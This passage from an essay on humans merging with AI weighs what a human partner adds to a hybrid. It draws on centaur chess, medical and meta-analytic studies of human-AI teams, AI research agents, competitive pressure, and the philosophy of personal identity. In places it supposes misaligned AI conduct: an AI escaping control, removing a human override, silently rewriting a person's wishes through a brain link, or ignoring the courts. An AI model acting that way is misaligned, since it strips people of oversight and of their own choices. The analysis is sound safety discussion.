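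AI would speed up the design of implants more than their testing. It could design a thousand electrodes in an afternoon, but Neuralink had to implant threads in Arbaugh's brain and wait to find out that they would move. If regulators want to know whether an implant is safe after ten years, someone must first live with one for that long, unless AI can simulate a living brain well enough to convince them.

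The reply also changes the order of events, because a very advanced AI that is needed to develop the interfaces will exist before most people can merge with AI. The proposal has the best chance if the work can be done by an AI that is better than people at neuroscience but can't escape their control, since such an AI might do it safely. If only a superintelligence could do the work, people would have to rely on its goodwill before they could merge with it, and it would have to want to connect to minds that produce about 10 bits a second.

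## What the human part would add to a hybrid

Suppose a human brain and an AI system are connected so closely that they act as one agent, a hybrid. Anyone who could build a hybrid could also run the AI alone, and the AI half might one day be able to function without the human half. Either way, the human half is worth keeping only if it contributes something the AI lacks.

Nobody has built a hybrid, so the nearest evidence comes from looser teams of people and machines. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, distinguish two ways to score such a team. If P(H), P(A) and P(H+A) are the performance of the human, the AI and the pair, then

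gain over the human = P(H+A) − P(H),

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

A human-AI team can easily beat its human member and still do worse than its AI alone. Someone who already has the AI needs synergy to justify adding a person, meaning the team must do better than either member would alone.

### Centaur chess

In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players could consult a program during the game. Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let people, programs and mixed teams compete against one another. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that the mixed teams, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Centaur players said it helped to know what their program was good and bad at.

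The mixed teams' advantage over computers alone was probably modest. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan checked the games with a later program, Stockfish 4. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's moves most often, mixed teams produced 85 and computers alone produced 15. But when he ranked performances by the size of their mistakes, the mixed teams did slightly worse than the computers.

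According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), programs had improved so much that this kind of help had not made sense for years. Choosing between programs has become useful again, but a program now makes the choice. Tom Zahavy and colleagues combined up to ten AI systems, starting with AlphaZero, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers, is the best place to look for any remaining human contribution. In the 1960s Hans Berliner won the world championship three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In the 32nd championship, by contrast, 119 of the 136 games were draws, and human error decided some of the others, according to Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022).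 The winner, Jon Edwards, denies that the best computer simply won. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he writes that he came up with the new ideas and long manoeuvres himself and used computers to check them. He thinks computers are still weak at long-term planning in fixed positions. He may be right, but one champion's account of his own games is limited evidence, and with so many draws, there is little room for anyone's ideas to affect the result.

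Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for the missing synergy with a simulation. They paired Leela, a program that had learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate strong human amateurs. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. Over 1,000 games against another program, counting a draw as half a win, the teams scored as follows:

| Who chose the move | Score |
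|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A strong chess program as manager | 48–50% |
| A manager trained on the results of earlier games | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue | 80% |

The researchers then replaced Leela with stronger versions. Once Leela was much stronger than its partner, neither realistic manager could beat Leela playing alone, though the oracle still could. So the weaker partner sometimes had a better move, but the realistic managers could not reliably identify those cases.

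This helps the case for hybrids a little, because it shows that a much weaker mind can still contribute. But the "human" in the experiment was a program, so an AI that wanted a human-like second opinion on chess could use Maia instead of a person.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a person who overrules a far stronger machine as an "asymmetric error channel". The machine's choice is already good, so the person has few chances to improve it and many to spoil it. They think human contributions may move to other levels, such as choosing objectives and handling exceptions. Chess provides little evidence about choosing objectives, because its rules already define winning.

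### Doctors, hotel reviews and birds

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about medicine in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, saying that doctors who use AI for diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. A small trial supports them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, someone had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's job.

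*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that tested people, AI and the two together. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered the score by 0.54. In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the team with 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when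 to trust the AI.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the results are much better evidence about people supervising AI than about a well-designed division of labour.

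*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, found much the same pattern. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked small samples. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 lower than either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the studies differed in too many ways to show that this was the cause.

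These results don't rule out a useful hybrid, because a brain connected directly to an AI might share information better than a doctor reading advice on a screen. But a faster connection would not by itself help the hybrid judge whether its human or AI part was right when they disagreed. The pattern is also discouraging for a merger with a superintelligence, which would be better than its human partner at nearly everything.

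### People in AI research

AI research is a useful test because it includes both tasks with a clear score and questions for which nobody has defined success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind. They gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

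The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one test with a different model.

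Agents did much better when they had a score to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public tests. They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas for all seven faults the researchers had worked on, and took 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But starting the agents from human ideas did not help them. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

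People still chose the faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues propose that people decide what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

People therefore judged the quality of the work and decided what was worth doing. Later models may learn to judge whether an experiment answers a question, but deciding that flattery is a fault worth fixing depends partly on what people want from AI. If the human half of a hybrid has a lasting role, that role is more likely to be supplying goals than checking work.

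### The limbic-system comparison

Musk describes AI as a third layer of the mind, added to the limbic system and the cortex. The limbic system is much worse at planning than the cortex, yet a hungry person uses the cortex to find food. If AI served people as the cortex serves hunger, the human part of a hybrid could supply the wants and leave the thinking to the AI, so it wouldn't have to be good at anything.

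Neuroscientists consider this division of the brain much too simple, but the argument depends only on the fact that intelligence can serve wants it did not choose. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, whose brain tumour had damaged an area that connects emotion with decisions. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. Without normal feelings to guide his intelligence, he mostly failed to settle on anything, rather than pursuing some other project.

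An AI might not be like that. As niplav objects, the limbic system is not like a more intelligent optimiser with different goals from the cortex. The two evolved together, share a body and die together. An AI trained separately could already have goals when it was connected, and could probably survive the person's death.

Even within one brain, the more intelligent part does not always serve the desires that come from the rest. People who want to lose weight, for example, may take drugs such as semaglutide to reduce their appetite. An AI that could write to the brain might likewise change any inconvenient human wish, and the person might feel no conflict afterwards. If the AI's thoughts felt like the person's own, as Musk expects, the change would be harder to notice.

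A stronger version would let the person override any of the AI's decisions. niplav points out that an AI whose goals differed from the person's would then have a reason to remove the override. The merger would be safe only if the AI already had the right goals or was not trying to maximise anything, and in either case the merger would not be what made it safe.

niplav also considers using people for the parts of an AI that are most likely to go wrong. A person might do the long-term planning, for example, while the AI handled the short-term steps. This would give the human half a real job, much like the one Edwards says he does in chess. But the person would have to understand what the AI was reporting, and as AI became more capable it might use concepts that were hard to translate into human ones. The person would also slow it down.

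### Competition from AI alone

Suppose a project involves 100 decisions, and an AI takes one minute over each. If the human half of a hybrid also considers each decision for ten minutes, the hybrid needs 1,100 minutes, compared with 100 for the AI alone. To compete, the hybrid could let its human half consider only five of the decisions, cutting its time to 150 minutes. If AI then became ten times faster, the AI alone would finish in 10 minutes, while the hybrid would need 60. To keep competing, the human half would have to consider even fewer decisions.

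This can happen even if nobody dislikes people. Each time AI improves, the hybrids that give it more of the work finish sooner, and those that don't may lose customers, money or wars. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described an extreme result in which uploaded human minds replace their own faculties one by one with more efficient standard modules, until the economy is enormously productive but perhaps nobody in it is conscious.

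The argument is strongest when speed decides who wins and the human part adds little. If ten minutes of human thought prevented a disastrous mistake, the slower hybrid could do better. But the chess results suggest that such contributions become rare and hard to identify as the gap in ability between humans and AI grows.

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy wants to develop brain-computer interfaces quickly so that people can compete with superintelligence. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he rejects slowing AI down because a group that refused to slow down could dominate the rest. The same reasoning counts against his own plan, because a group that gave up on hybrids and ran faster AIs alone could dominate the people who had merged. McConaghy also hopes that some future minds will at least have human origins, which is easier to achieve but could happen even if all human activity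 ended.

### Law, ownership and preference

Laws can reserve jobs for people whether or not people do them best. British companies, for example, must have at least one human director. A similar law could require a person to approve important decisions in every hybrid, but it would be much harder to ensure that the person had seriously considered them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims that they rejected with the help of an algorithm. Cigna disputed the report, but if it was accurate, the doctors were part of the process but did almost none of the thinking.

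Ownership might protect the human half better, because owners don't have to be useful. A shareholder can receive dividends without contributing to a company's work. If the human half of each hybrid legally owned the AI half, it could keep its share of the income while the AI did everything. This would protect people's lives and comfort more than their influence. It would also work only if the AI could not ignore the courts and owners did not prefer to sell their hybrids to somebody running AI alone.

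People might also prefer to remain human. Programs have been far better at chess than people for about two decades, but spectators still follow human tournaments, which have survived because their organisers ban computer help. A similar preference could preserve human work in art, sport or politics, as long as people had the money or power to enforce it. It would be harder to maintain in war, where the other side need not accept the rules.

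Many hybrids might want to keep their human half active but feel unable to if their rivals did not do the same. They would need an agreement that covered everyone and a way to detect cheating. A single dominant hybrid would have no such rivals, so it could accept being slow. The human half's survival would then depend on what the AI half wanted.

### Whether the person would survive

Even if the AI half were kind and nobody were competing with it, people would still need to know whether merging would kill them or let them survive. The philosopher Susan Schneider asks this question in *Artificial You* (2019) and argues that the answer depends on what a person is.

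Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Daniel's original brain every month with chips that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the original tissue is left. He still remembers his sister's birthday and tells the same bad jokes, and his friends notice no difference.

On the psychological view, Daniel has survived, because his memories, character and intentions continued without a break. Ray Kurzweil holds a version of this view in which a person is a pattern of information. The best-known problem with the psychological view is copying. Suppose the hospital made a second set of chips and assembled them in another body. Two men would remember Daniel's childhood and expect to go home to his wife. They can't both be Daniel, since one could die while the other lived, but the view gives no obvious reason to choose between them. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that identity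 matters less than people think, and that what matters is whether the memories and character continue.

On a brain-based view, Daniel is his living brain, or at least cannot exist without it. By the end he has died, and a machine that believes it is Daniel has taken his place. But no single operation seems to have killed him, because people survive losing 1% of their brain. The brain also replaces most of its molecules over time, so a defender of this view has to explain why a person survives that replacement but not replacement by chips.

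People who believe in souls would say Daniel survives if his soul stays with the chips, but no test could show whether it did. Others, including many Buddhists, deny that Daniel ever had a lasting self. They would say he is related to the Daniel of the start in much the same way as anyone is related to the person they were eight years ago.

The philosopher David Chalmers used gradual replacement to argue that the chips would be conscious. If Daniel's experience faded as the chips went in, he would go on saying that colours looked vivid when he could barely see them. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument doesn't show that the person who is conscious at the end is still Daniel.

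Schneider recommends caution, because someone who chose a radical merger might be killing themselves without knowing it. She adds that even the pattern view is less reassuring than it seems, since the purpose of enhancement is to change the pattern. Daniel's chips were exact replacements. If they had made him a million times faster, he might have lost interest in his marriage, as most adults have in the toys they had at three. People do survive growing up, so large changes aren't always fatal, but nobody has a good account of how much change a person can survive.

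Most proposals to merge would add AI to the brain instead of replacing it. Suppose Daniel's brain stays intact and at first does half the hybrid's thinking. If the amount of thinking the AI does relative to his brain doubles every year, after 20 years his brain does about a millionth of the total. On the brain-based view, Daniel is still alive, though he is a very small part of something else. On the psychological view, the whole hybrid might be Daniel, if it has kept his memories and still cares about what he cared about. But it could store those memories outside his brain, and by the same reasoning it would still be Daniel after discarding the brain.
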